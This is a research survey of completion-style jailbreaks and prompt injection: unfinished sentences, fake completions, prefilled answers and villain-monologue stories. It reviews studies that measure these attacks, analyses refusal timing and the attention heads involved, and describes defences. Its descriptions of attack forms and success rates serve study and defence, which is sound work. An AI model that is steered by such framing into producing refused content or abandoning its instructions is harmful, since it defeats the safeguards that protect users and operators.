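# Text completion and story continuation as jailbreak and prompt injection techniques

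## What completion attacks are and how they got their name

A completion attack is an attempt to get unwanted output from a language model by giving it unfinished text instead of a request. The text breaks off where the most natural next words are the ones the attacker wants, and the model supplies them. The text may be half a sentence, a scene in a story, or a dialogue that stops just before a character speaks. Researchers first named the technique in May 2023, as "text completion as instruction," but the behavior it exploits is older than chatbots and comes from how language models learn.

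### Prediction, instructions and turns

In the first phase of training, a language model learns to predict text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, and at each point it learns to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). It generates text by choosing a token according to those probabilities, appending it, and repeating the process. At this stage, the model has not yet learned to respond to users. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because web pages contain both.

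In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model further on requests paired with good replies, some of which are refusals. The resulting model behaves like an assistant, but it still generates text token by token and receives the whole conversation as one long string. Hidden markers in that string, the chat template, indicate which text is the user's and where the model's answer begins.

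*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) reports that models typically refuse a harmful request when a cue to continue follows it inside the user's turn, but that moving the same cue just past the marker that ends the turn can make them comply. Writing the first words of the model's answer on the answer's side of the template is called prefilling. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can edit the template, but a person typing into a commercial chat window usually cannot.

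The attacker's problem has a compact mathematical form. In *SafeThinker* (2026), a paper on defenses, the attacker searches for an opening $x_{1:n-1}$ that makes a harmful continuation $x_{n:}$, of length $m$, as probable as possible:

$$\max_{x_{1:n-1}} \prod_{i=0}^{m-1} p_\theta(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1}), \qquad x_{n:} \in \mathcal{H}$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model's next-token probability and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of harmful texts. Every jailbreak fits this description, including those made of gibberish or elaborate instructions. A completion attack is a jailbreak whose opening works because it reads as the start of the text the attacker wants.

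Completion attacks can be used for jailbreaking or prompt injection. A jailbreak gets a model to produce content that its safety training taught it to refuse. Prompt injection overrides the instructions of an application or its user. For example, getting a translation bot to recite its developer's confidential instructions is prompt injection, even though the model's safety training may not forbid reciting instructions. Evidence about one type of attack does not automatically apply to the other.

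Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\mathrm{Harmful}(Y^{(i)}) > \tau\right]$$

A judge, usually another model, scores each of $N$ outputs for harmfulness between 0 and 1, and the attack success rate is the share of outputs that score above a threshold $\tau$. A stricter judge or a higher threshold lowers the rate even if the model under attack stays the same, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

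### Three forms

To illustrate the forms with a harmless example, suppose a developer has told a model to translate users' messages into Spanish, and an attacker wants it to print "I have been PWNED" instead ("pwned" is gamers' slang for "defeated").

The attacker types a sentence that stops just before the phrase they want the model to write. If the model completes the sentence instead of translating it, it writes the phrase.

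With an unfinished story, the attacker writes a scene that stops when a character is about to announce the phrase. The story gives the character a reason to say it, so the plot as well as the grammar makes the phrase a likely next line.

A fake completion exploits the same tendency to produce the likeliest continuation. The attacker types a sentence, adds what looks like the bot's finished translation of it, and then writes a new task. Because the translation already appears to be done, the likeliest continuation is a response to the new task.

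### From toxic sentences to a named attack

The experiments behind the name date from 2020 to 2023 and tested models that are now several generations old, so their success rates don't show how well these attacks work on current systems.

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested how models without safety training continue ordinary sentence openings. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity, and cut each sentence in half. GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, and CTRL (in a web setting and a Wikipedia setting) continued each opening 25 times, by up to 20 tokens, and an automatic classifier scored the continuations for toxicity. The probability of at least one toxic continuation in the 25 tries was 0.44 to 0.60 for non-toxic openings, depending on the model, and 0.82 to 0.90 for toxic ones.

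The criterion of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries is easy to meet. If all openings carried the same risk, a probability of 0.5 over 25 tries would mean a little under 3% per try. Even without an opening, GPT-2 had a 0.33 probability of producing toxic text over 25 tries, compared with 0.48 when given a non-toxic opening.

An opening scored as non-toxic could still come from a toxic sentence. Half of the 100,000 sentences scored as toxic when whole, but only about 22,000 of the openings did, so at least 27,000 of the roughly 77,000 non-toxic openings came from sentences that turned toxic later. A harmless-looking opening with a toxic continuation is very close to what a completion attack uses. When Gehman and colleagues blocked a list of offensive words, GPT-2's figure fell only from 0.48 to 0.43, whereas further training on non-toxic text brought it down to 0.23. The experiment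 was not an attack, though, and these models had no refusals to get around.

In *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023) made the observation one of their seven types of attack, crediting the earlier work. Four of the types rely on instructions, such as a direct order to ignore the developer's prompt. The other three are text completion as instruction, encoded text, and misleading series of examples. They define text completion as instruction as giving the model an incomplete sentence, "thereby forcing the model to complete the sentence" and drop its earlier instructions.

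They tested attacks on applications, in which the attacker tried to make the model print a target phrase, leak its prompt, or output nothing. They call this jailbreaking, though the current term is prompt injection. The revised version of the study, presented at a conference in May 2024, covers nine models and four tasks: translation, text classification, summarization and code generation. It lists no text-completion prompt for translation, so the results for text completion come from the other three tasks. The table compares its success rates with those of two better-known types, the direct order and "cognitive hacking," in which the attacker invents a persona or situation that seems to justify the behavior.

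| Model | Text completion as instruction | Direct instruction | Cognitive hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49.9% | 56.9% | 99.5% |
| OPT | 47.0% | 48.9% | 51.2% |
| BLOOM | 43.7% | 51.1% | 49.3% |
| Codex | 33.4% | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Ada | 20.9% | 37.7% | 54.7% |
| text-davinci-002 | 0% | 42.2% | 50.3% |
| Curie | 0% | 26.5% | 50.3% |
| Babbage | 0% | 28.7% | 50.3% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 0% | 28.3% | 40.3% |

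These numbers are less reliable than their decimals suggest. Rao and colleagues obtained them by running simple string checks on a subset of the attacks, about 2,400 samples out of 3,700. The check for leaked prompts counted any five-word run shared by the input and output as a leak, even if the model had only echoed its input. OPT met this test in 99.6% of cases across all attack types but printed the target phrase in 3.4%, so much of its 47% for text completion is probably echoed input. When people judged 800 of the outputs, they agreed with the string checks on 462, or 58%.

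The category also overlaps with direct orders. Its prompts for the classification task open by telling the model to ignore what came before, an order that text-completion attacks supposedly do without. The safest reading is that text completion diverted some 2023 models but not others. It was no more effective than the direct order on any of the nine models.

The name reached a wider public through a competition that Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues ran in May and June 2023 and describe in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023). More than 2,800 people from over 50 countries wrote more than 600,000 prompts. Each of the ten challenges consisted of a template from a plausible application (a translator, a search engine, a story writer) with a gap for the contestant's text, and contestants could choose among GPT-3, ChatGPT and FLAN-T5-XXL. They solved nine challenges within the first few days,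 but nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emoji. In the practice area, 7.7% of prompts succeeded, compared with 83.2% of formal submissions.

The organizers assembled a taxonomy of 29 techniques from these prompts and the existing literature. Text completion as instruction appears in its appendix as a kind of task deflection, which is an attack that hides one task inside another. Their example is half a sentence about how people break into cars. It contains no command, but finishing it means giving instructions for breaking in. Rao and colleagues had classified this type as an attack that uses no instruction, whereas Schulhoff and colleagues treat the instruction as implied. The second view seems more useful to a defender. A filter that looks for commands will miss the fragment either way, but a system could in principle infer the implied request and refuse it.

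The competition provides little evidence of how well the form works. To see which techniques contestants favored, the organizers had GPT-4 sort 1,000 prompts into the categories, and its labels matched their own about 75% of the time. Even the ranking is unclear. Leaving aside plain and compound instructions, the article names orders to ignore the context as the most common technique in one place and continuations of the context in another. Frequency is also a poor measure of effectiveness here, because the scoring influenced what people wrote. Shorter prompts earned more points, and a success against ChatGPT counted double.

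A larger limitation is the difference between the contest's goal and the harm that jailbreaks cause. Contestants had to extract the phrase "I have been PWNED" or a hidden key. The organizers chose these targets so that a program could check success and no one would generate anything harmful. They argue that a model which can be made to print an arbitrary phrase may also print toxic text. That inference is weak because safety training gives a model no reason to refuse the phrase, so contestants only had to overcome the application's instructions. HackAPrompt does not measure how often an unfinished sentence draws out content that a model would refuse on request. Its results also dated quickly. Prompts that had beaten ChatGPT transferred poorly when the organizers reran them on a newer version of the same model.

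### How common the form was

A completion attack takes no technical knowledge, and it would be natural to suppose that early jailbreakers used it constantly. The best contemporary count does not bear this out. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, gathered 78 prompts from a website where people shared jailbreaks, covering February to April 2023, and sorted them by hand into ten patterns, one of which was "text continuation." Their tables report 75 attempts per scenario for that pattern, at 25 attempts per prompt, so it covers three prompts: 3.8% of the collection. By the same arithmetic, character role play covers 70. (One prompt could carry several labels.)

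The three text continuation prompts were not unusually effective either. Two of the study's eight prohibited topics had no restrictions in practice. On the other six, text continuation succeeded in 73% of attempts and role play in 83%, though the difference means little with only three text continuation prompts. Forum discussion also focused on a different technique. Rao and colleagues collected about 66,000 Reddit posts in March 2023 and found that discussion of jailbreaks was mostly about "DAN," a persona prompt.

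But 3.8% may well be too low, because it depends on where one draws the line between continuing a text and playing a role. Liu and colleagues illustrate jailbreaking with a scene in which a captured hero listens to a villain explain his plan. The prompt ends with the villain speaking the user's question, and the model has to continue from there. They discuss it as role play, but it is structured as an unfinished story, and some of the other 69 role-play prompts may be too.

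The names have kept changing. The two 2026 papers that return to the bare unfinished sentence don't use the 2023 name. One uses the term "incomplete prompt" jailbreaks, and the other uses "continuation-triggered" jailbreaks.

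## Two 2026 studies of why models finish harmful sentences

A model that refuses a harmful request may still finish a sentence that amounts to the same request. Both parts of the usual explanation predate the 2026 experiments that test it.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, supplied the first part of the explanation, which they call competing objectives. An attacker can write a prompt that sets a chat model's training to predict text and follow instructions against its training to avoid harm. In one of their attacks, the user tells the model to open its answer with a harmless, enthusiastic phrase and then respond to a prohibited request. The instruction looks innocent, but in ordinary text a refusal would rarely follow such a phrase. GPT-4 complied with seven of 32 prohibited requests (22%), compared with two (6%) when the opening was a neutral greeting. Claude v1.3 complied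 with none in either case. Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger won't solve the problem, because the conflict lies in the training objective. OpenAI's published training method for InstructGPT, for example, penalizes the model for drifting from its text-predicting base even during safety training. The researchers couldn't examine either model's internals, so their evidence is indirect.

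The second part concerns where in an answer refusal training acts. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave chat models and their base versions the same harmful answers and compared their predictions at each token. Their measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign identical probabilities and grows as they disagree:

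$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before token $k$. For Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. Conversely, when Qi and colleagues started the Llama-2-7B base model's answers with a short apology, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training. They call this pattern shallow safety alignment, and *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still cites their work as a description of current models.

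Together, the two parts predict that an unfinished sentence will be dangerous, because the model uses its first few tokens to complete the sentence instead of refusing. But Wei and colleagues also describe another failure, mismatched generalization, in which safety training doesn't cover an input that the model can otherwise handle. Unfinished questions might get through because safety training contains few of them. The timing of refusals offers some evidence about which explanation is right. If coherence is holding the refusal back, the refusal should become more likely once the sentence ends.

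### Whole and unfinished questions

In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi wrote 210 harmful questions, 30 in each of seven categories such as fraud and malware. They gave the models each question both whole and unfinished, with the unfinished version replacing the question mark with a comma and one of nine types of cue. A harmless equivalent would be a question about baking bread followed by a comma and the start of an answer. They tested six open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families and used another Gemma model to score the outputs. One of the six was a base model that stopped at once when given a whole question, so the two versions can be meaningfully compared only on the five instruction-tuned models.

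Overall, 26.4% of whole questions and 38.4% of unfinished ones succeeded. Those figures leniently count any harm score above zero, although the judge's instructions describe scores up to 0.2 as containing no harmful content. Without those scores, the rates are 22.5% and 35.6%. If success requires a score above 0.5, they drop to 13.8% and 25.0%. The gap remains under the stricter thresholds and grows in relative terms, with unfinished questions going from about 1.5 times the success rate of whole ones to 1.8 times. Human judges also found a gap, counting 24.8% of Llama's answers to whole questions and 47.1% of its continuations after one type of cue as harmful. The Gemma judge counted 32.9% and 63.3%.

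The chat template matters more than the threshold. Kim and colleagues compared two models with and without it:

| Model | Chat template | Whole question | Unfinished question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Off | 32.9% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | On | 16.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Off | 24.3% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | On | 42.4% | 65.5% |

The main experiments appear to have left the template off. The 32.9% for whole questions on Llama reappears in the comparison of judges, and in one sample output a chat model adds to the user's question instead of answering it. Without the template's markers, an unfinished question works much like a prefilled answer. With the template on, Llama's gap shrinks to 1.5 percentage points, or about three questions in 210, which is too small to mean much. Qwen3-4B's gap grows to 23 points. Kim and colleagues don't explain why the template made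 Qwen more vulnerable. Perhaps the model often rambled without it, and the judge scored the rambling as harmless.

They also report that newer models resist better, but this too seems to depend on the template. On unfinished questions, Qwen3-4B (2025) did better than Llama 3.1 (2024) with the template off and far worse with it on.

The timing of refusals is better evidence for competing objectives. Kim and colleagues recorded where in each output a refusal began, and most began after the model had finished the sentence, too late to prevent the harmful content. Telling the model not to end the sentence delayed the refusal further. Both results would be expected if the model can refuse only at a point where a refusal fits the text. Unfamiliarity could still play a part, since the position after a full stop may also be more like the places where the model learned to refuse.

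The nine types of cue differed widely in effectiveness. Those that promised a method or imposed a fixed format worked best for the attacker, while hypothetical and self-correcting ones did worse than the plain question. Kim and colleagues suggest that a hypothetical cue makes the request seem more distant and that a correction prompts the model to reconsider, but they didn't test either idea. A single hypothetical word also provides much less fictional context than a story, so the result is only weak evidence about fiction. The ranking also varied by model. On GPT-4o, the fixed-format cue had the lowest average harm score of the nine, although every average was tiny (0.017 to 0.041).

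### Training and steering against unfinished questions

Kim and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to break off and refuse mid-sentence, with 1,000 unfinished prompts covering three types of cue. Attacks using one of the three became clearly less successful, but attacks using the other two succeeded about as often as before. Among the cue types left out of training, fixed-format cues became less effective, while most of the others became more effective. The model's resistance improved more on whole questions than on unfinished ones, even though every training example was unfinished. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model learned to recognize particular phrases rather than the general pattern. Layout may also have contributed, because the training examples had labeled instructions and responses, whereas the main tests seem to have used bare text.

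On Qwen3-4B, the same approach made refusals come sooner, but it also raised the attack success rate and lowered the quality of the text. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch of styles, because this model tends to reinterpret a harmful request as a safe one and seldom refuses outright.

They then tried intervening while the model generated text. They looked for neurons, single units in the network whose activation varies from token to token, that correlated with sentence-ending punctuation. They named these termination neurons and multiplied their activations in two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Gemma-3-4B-IT. Doubling the activations produced more immediate refusals and less harmful text. Quadrupling them made refusals less common and led the models to write unrelated material.

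Kim and colleagues found "continuation neurons" using a different method. They gave the model one instruction to stop at any harmful request and another to keep the sentence going forever, then selected the neurons that were active only under the second. Amplifying these neurons made harmful output more common. Reducing them to a quarter of their normal level made the model refuse more harmful prompts and hardly affected its answers to harmless ones. Both interventions fit the idea that ending the sentence gives the model a chance to refuse, but the useful range is narrow, and anyone running an open-weight model can switch the intervention off.

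### Attention heads for safety and continuation

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues looked for the conflict inside the model. Their attack only moves a cue past the end of the user's turn. This allows a cleaner comparison than testing a complete question against an unfinished one, which also changes the wording.

They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the one the model is processing. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 of them. To find the ones involved in the attack, they used path patching. They ran the model on the prompt it refuses and on the prompt that succeeds, then repeated a run with one head's activation copied in from the other. If the copied activation changes the model's predictions a lot, that head helps to account for the difference between refusing and complying. They scored each head like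 this:

$$\Delta_{\text{patch}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{cl}} \,\|\, P_*) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{cl}} \,\|\, P_{\mathrm{pt}})$$

$P_{\mathrm{cl}}$, $P_*$ and $P_{\mathrm{pt}}$ are the predictions in the refused run, the successful attack and the patched run. The published description appears to reverse the direction of patching. If the researchers copied activations from the successful attack into the refused run, as described, a head that does nothing would get the highest score. They interpret a high score as a sign that the head restores refusal, which fits copying from the refused run into the successful attack. The later tests intervene on the selected heads directly, so they don't rest on this formula alone.

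In those tests, Deng and colleagues set each of the ten highest-scoring heads to zero while running the attack. They called a head a safety head if zeroing it made the attack succeed more often, and a continuation head if zeroing it made the attack succeed less often. They then zeroed or amplified several heads of the same type together. The table gives attack success rates for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with three heads of each type, on three collections of harmful instructions.

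| Intervention | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (attack only) | 16.0% | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| Safety heads × 5 | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Safety heads zeroed | 34.0% | 38.0% | 75.0% |
| Continuation heads × 5 | 64.2% | 63.0% | 92.0% |
| Continuation heads zeroed | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |

The zeroing results are partly true by definition, because the heads were named for the effect of zeroing them. Amplification is a more independent check, and it moved the success rate in the expected direction on all three collections. Zeroing random heads left the rate on AdvBench almost unchanged, at 15.6%. The two types of head do not have equal and opposite effects. Removing all three continuation heads lowered the AdvBench rate by only about five points, so most of the tendency to continue must come from elsewhere in the network. The jump to 64.2% came from running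 these heads at five times their normal strength, which the attack itself does not do.

The safety heads also seem to serve different functions in different models. Deng and colleagues asked each model whether an instruction was harmful, so the correct answer was "yes", not a refusal. Zeroing LLaMA's safety heads cut its detection of harmful instructions from 89.0% to 51.5%, which suggests they help the model recognize harm. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, zeroing them made no difference, but amplifying them fivefold lowered detection from 97.1% to 44.6%. The researchers infer that Qwen's safety heads drive refusal, though the amplification might instead have damaged the model's answers.

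They turned the two types of head into a defense. It combines three sets of logits, the raw scores behind a model's next-token probabilities:

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{safety}} - z_{\text{cont}})$$

The first set comes from the unmodified model, the second from a run with the safety heads amplified, and the third from a run with the continuation heads amplified. The adjustment raises a token's score if the token scored higher in the safety run than in the continuation run, and lowers it if the token scored lower. The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. Because each token requires three runs of the model, Deng and colleagues also used distillation, training a copy of the model to reproduce the steered output in a single run.

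Distillation cut the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 36% to 8% on JailbreakBench and from 68% to 5% on MaliciousInstruct. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at 74.1%, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, went from 72.5% to 71.9%. Ordinary safety fine-tuning brought the attack rates down to 18% and 11% but lowered the IFEval score by 13 points. On LLaMA, ordinary fine-tuning stopped slightly more attacks than distillation did, but distillation better preserved the model's abilities. Steering with random heads achieved little on either model, which is good evidence that the choice of heads matters.

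These results cover two older 7-billion-parameter models. Deng and colleagues also stopped every output after 32 tokens, which leaves little room to see a model change course later, as Kim and colleagues found models often do. The values of $\alpha$ were the ones that worked best on the same two collections used to report the results, which probably makes the defense look slightly better than it is. The defense was not tested against attacks adapted to it, and neither MMLU nor IFEval measures whether a model has started refusing harmless requests.

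### Who can write the model's first words

The attack that Deng and colleagues studied requires prefilling the model's answer, whereas anyone can type an unfinished question into a chat window. Prefilling is generally effective. When Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful output 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens the rate rose to 57.0%. Newer models of similar size are not necessarily safer. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) reports that three simple prefills had combined success rates of 90% on Llama-3.1-8B and 99% on Qwen3-8B.

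Training can make models more resistant to prefilling. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off, often in mid-sentence, and a refusal follows. They placed the break anywhere from the start of the answer to 100 tokens in, and mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. The prefilling success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat fell to between 2.8% and 4.5%, while the model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. *SafeThinker* applies the same training method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where it cut the prefilling success rate from between 68.5% and 81.5% to 0.6%. The full SafeThinker system, which routes each prompt to one of several defenses, did somewhat worse, with a rate of 3.3% to 5.5%.

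Varying the breaking point may explain why tuning worked in the other two studies but failed for Kim and colleagues, but the tests weren't equally hard. Kim and colleagues tested cues that the training had left out, whereas the prefills in the other two studies were the openings of ready-made harmful answers, much like the training examples.

A company that hosts a model can also reject prefilled answers altogether, but this blocks ordinary uses of prefilling too. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it in 2025 for skipping preambles and producing structured formats. Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature, and according to its *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), a prefilled request to those models returns an error. Kien Do, a developer at the security company TrendAI, found in April 2026 that OpenAI's interface and Amazon's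 Bedrock service also blocked prefilling. Do quotes an OpenAI engineer's reason for not offering it: "it gets around some of our policy/safety training."

Other hosts still allow prefills. In Do's survey, Google's Vertex AI accepted them for Gemini, and Microsoft's Azure accepted them for GPT-4o through a proxy. Huawei Cloud still documented the feature in August 2026, and SiliconFlow offers it on hosted open-weight models, with GLM-5.1 as its example. Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* described an equivalent for its Qwen models in 2025. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, the documentation for a tool that connects applications to many providers, lists DeepSeek and Mistral as supporting prefills. Even when a host accepts a harmful prefill, the model may still refuse, or the host may filter the answer.

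When users run an open-weight model themselves, no host can block prefills, and common software for running these models accepts them by default. A user who wants harmful output can also retrain the model. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Their recovery training did not prevent this kind of attack either.

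## Harmful requests inside unfinished stories

Like a bare unfinished sentence, an unfinished story gives the model a topic and a gap to fill, but it also supplies a speaker with a reason to talk. In Liu and colleagues' scene, a villain addresses a captured hero, so the model has to keep up the persona of someone who knows how the crime works and enjoys describing it. Villains in this kind of story explain their crimes, and because the speech has already started, the most likely continuation is more of it.

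A story may also delay the point at which a refusal fits. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, most refusals began only after the model had finished the sentence. A villain's monologue runs for many sentences, and each is naturally followed by another line from the villain. If coherence holds refusals back, a story should hold them back for longer. The researchers didn't test this prediction on stories, and the closest thing they tried, a cue marking the question as hypothetical, worked less well than the plain question.

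Rao and colleagues, who named the bare form, describe a prompt that combines it with a persona. The prompt orders the model to forget its instructions, asks it to imagine being a murderer, and then gives the first two words of the murderer's remark to someone nearby. They count three techniques in it: a direct order, cognitive hacking and text completion. The persona steers the remark toward harm, since the two opening words could just as well lead to a compliment. The opening words limit how the answer can start, since a model given only the persona could begin in any way, including with a refusal.

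Rao and colleagues offer this prompt to show how their categories combine, not as an experiment. Their hand-checked results for all attack types show that it is easier to make a model abandon its task than to make it do what the attacker wants. Depending on the model, 27% to 58% of outputs strayed from the assigned task, but only 11% to 20% achieved the attacker's goal.

Real users combine techniques too. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for jailbreaks. They kept about 16,850 prompts that had drawn a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. GPT-4 identified about six tactics per prompt on average, including tricks of genre, context, style and formatting. A story jailbreak written by a real user therefore probably contains other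 tricks, which makes it hard to attribute the result to the story.

### Jailbreak Mimicry

*Jailbreak Mimicry* (Ntais, 2025) automated the writing of narrative jailbreaks. Ntais trained Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, on 529 harmful requests, each paired with a narrative version that had worked on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. The trained model rewrote 200 other requests from the AdvBench collection, once each. On gpt-oss-20b, 81.0% of the rewritten requests succeeded, compared with 1.5% of direct ones.

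Much of that gap seems to come from learning which stories work, rather than from the story frame alone. When Ntais asked Llama-3-8B to rewrite the requests without any special training, only 12.0% succeeded, though the comparison is rough because the two rewriting models differ. Ntais also reports a 45.2% success rate for jailbreaks written by people. That figure probably comes from a different sample, since no whole number of successes out of 200 gives 45.2%.

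The trained model had probably seen near-copies of some test requests. Ntais drew 320 training requests from AdvBench, whose 520 items include 24 requests for bomb-making instructions, according to *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024).

Ntais sent the same 200 rewritten prompts to three other models. The table gives success rates for several kinds of request, with the number of requests in parentheses.

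| Kind of request | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3 | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (200) | 81.0% | 79.5% | 66.5% | 33.0% |
| Cybersecurity (72) | 93.1% | 88.9% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Psychological manipulation (21) | 52.4% | 42.9% | 76.2% | 23.8% |
| Misinformation and social engineering (18) | 88.9% | 100% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Financial crimes (13) | 76.9% | 92.3% | 69.2% | 30.8% |
| Illegal substances (11) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63.6% |

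Ntais concludes that technical requests are especially vulnerable, but this is mainly true of gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3. Gemini complied more often with requests about physical violence (40.7%) than with those about cybersecurity (25.0%), while gpt-oss-20b complied more often with those about cybersecurity (93.1%, against 55.6% for physical violence). Most categories also include few attempts, and even 11 successes in 11 attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%.

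Gemini's low overall rate also calls for some caution, because the rewriting model learned from stories that had worked against gpt-oss-20b. The other three columns therefore show how well such stories transfer to other models. A rewriting model trained on stories that had worked against Gemini might do better against it.

Ntais gives two accounts of how the answers were judged. According to the methods section, human experts rated every answer on whether it gave actionable help, and Claude Sonnet 4 assisted with the roughly 15% that they found unclear or disagreed about. According to the abstract, Claude scored the answers and people checked its scores. In both accounts, an answer had to do more than avoid a refusal to count as a success. GPT-4's cybersecurity rate is low partly because it often wrote code with too little detail to use, which Ntais counted as a failure. For Llama 3, Ntais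 counted answers that a separate filter had deleted, because a user could have read them as they appeared.

Ntais's prompts are not quite completion attacks, because each of the three worked examples ends by assigning the model a task. The examples cast the model as a screenwriter, a game designer and a cybersecurity teacher. The first two use fiction as an excuse for the request, and the third contains no fiction.

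### Literary disguises on newer models

Two 2026 studies from the Italian group Icaro Lab tested literary framing on more capable models. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues embedded harmful material in the plots of 40 short cyberpunk tales and asked models to analyze each tale using the folklorist Vladimir Propp's scheme of plot functions. Across 26 models, the attack succeeded 71.3% of the time on average. The rate was lowest for Claude Haiku 4.5 (33%) and highest for Qwen3-Max and Llama 4 Scout (94%). It was 43% for GPT-5, 56% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 82% for Gemini 3 Pro.

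These rates are hard to interpret. The study has no direct requests for comparison, and its tables are inconsistent about whether the average covers all 40 tales or only the ten most successful. The tales are also complete, and the model has to extract and elaborate a procedure that the attacker has already written into them, so some of the apparent successes may just repeat the attacker's own text.

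*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) did include a baseline of direct requests. The researchers had a model rewrite known harmful requests in five styles, including a tale, a theological debate and a stream-of-consciousness memoir, and tested them on 31 models. Direct requests succeeded 3.84% of the time, and rewritten ones 36.83% to 64.68%, depending on the style. Success rates varied even more between models: 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, 30.2% for GPT-5.4 and 73.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have since replaced these, but the results suggest that literary framing is not just a weakness of 2023 chatbots.

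The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Three open-weight models judged the answers, with instructions to label anything uncertain as unsafe. That rule matters little for a flat refusal, which is easy to recognize, but it matters more for a long literary analysis, which leaves much more room for doubt. The judging prompt also included only the answer, so the judges could not check whether it met the original request.

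### Usable information or a dark scene

A villain can sound menacing for a page without saying anything that would help a criminal. Whether that counts as a successful jailbreak depends on the judge. Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden requests with an automated judge, to measure how useful an answer is:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

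Here "refused" is 1 if the model refuses and 0 otherwise, and the judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 0 to 1. A vague monologue scores low even though the model did not refuse.

Souly and colleagues compared this judge and seven others with human ratings of 1,361 answers. Five of the seven overstated success by at least 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst, which only checked for refusal phrases, overstated it by 0.48.

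They also found that jailbreaks can make answers worse. They tried 37 of them on Dolphin, a model that answers harmful requests anyway, so any drop in its score had to come from lost ability. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to produce the poorest answers from Dolphin. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the same effect using models they had trained to refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Jailbreaking those models cut their accuracy by up to 92%.

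That reassurance is now weaker. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, using multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% with maximum reasoning. Ciphers caused most of the loss. Under jailbreaks based on role play and prompt injection, every model above Haiku lost less than 10%. A story therefore probably does little to impair a strong model's reasoning, but multiple-choice questions cannot show whether the model would write accurate details into a character's dialogue.

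Judging whether a jailbreak succeeded remains difficult even with better tools. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied 11 jailbreak methods to GPT-4o mini, discarded the refusals and labeled 330 of the remaining answers by hand. They counted an answer as a success only if it was on topic and complete. Their published accuracy figures imply that 73 of the 330 answers (22%) met that standard. Eight existing judging methods agreed with the hand labels 29% to 81% of the time. A judge that called every attack a failure would have agreed 78% of the time, more often than four of the eight methods.

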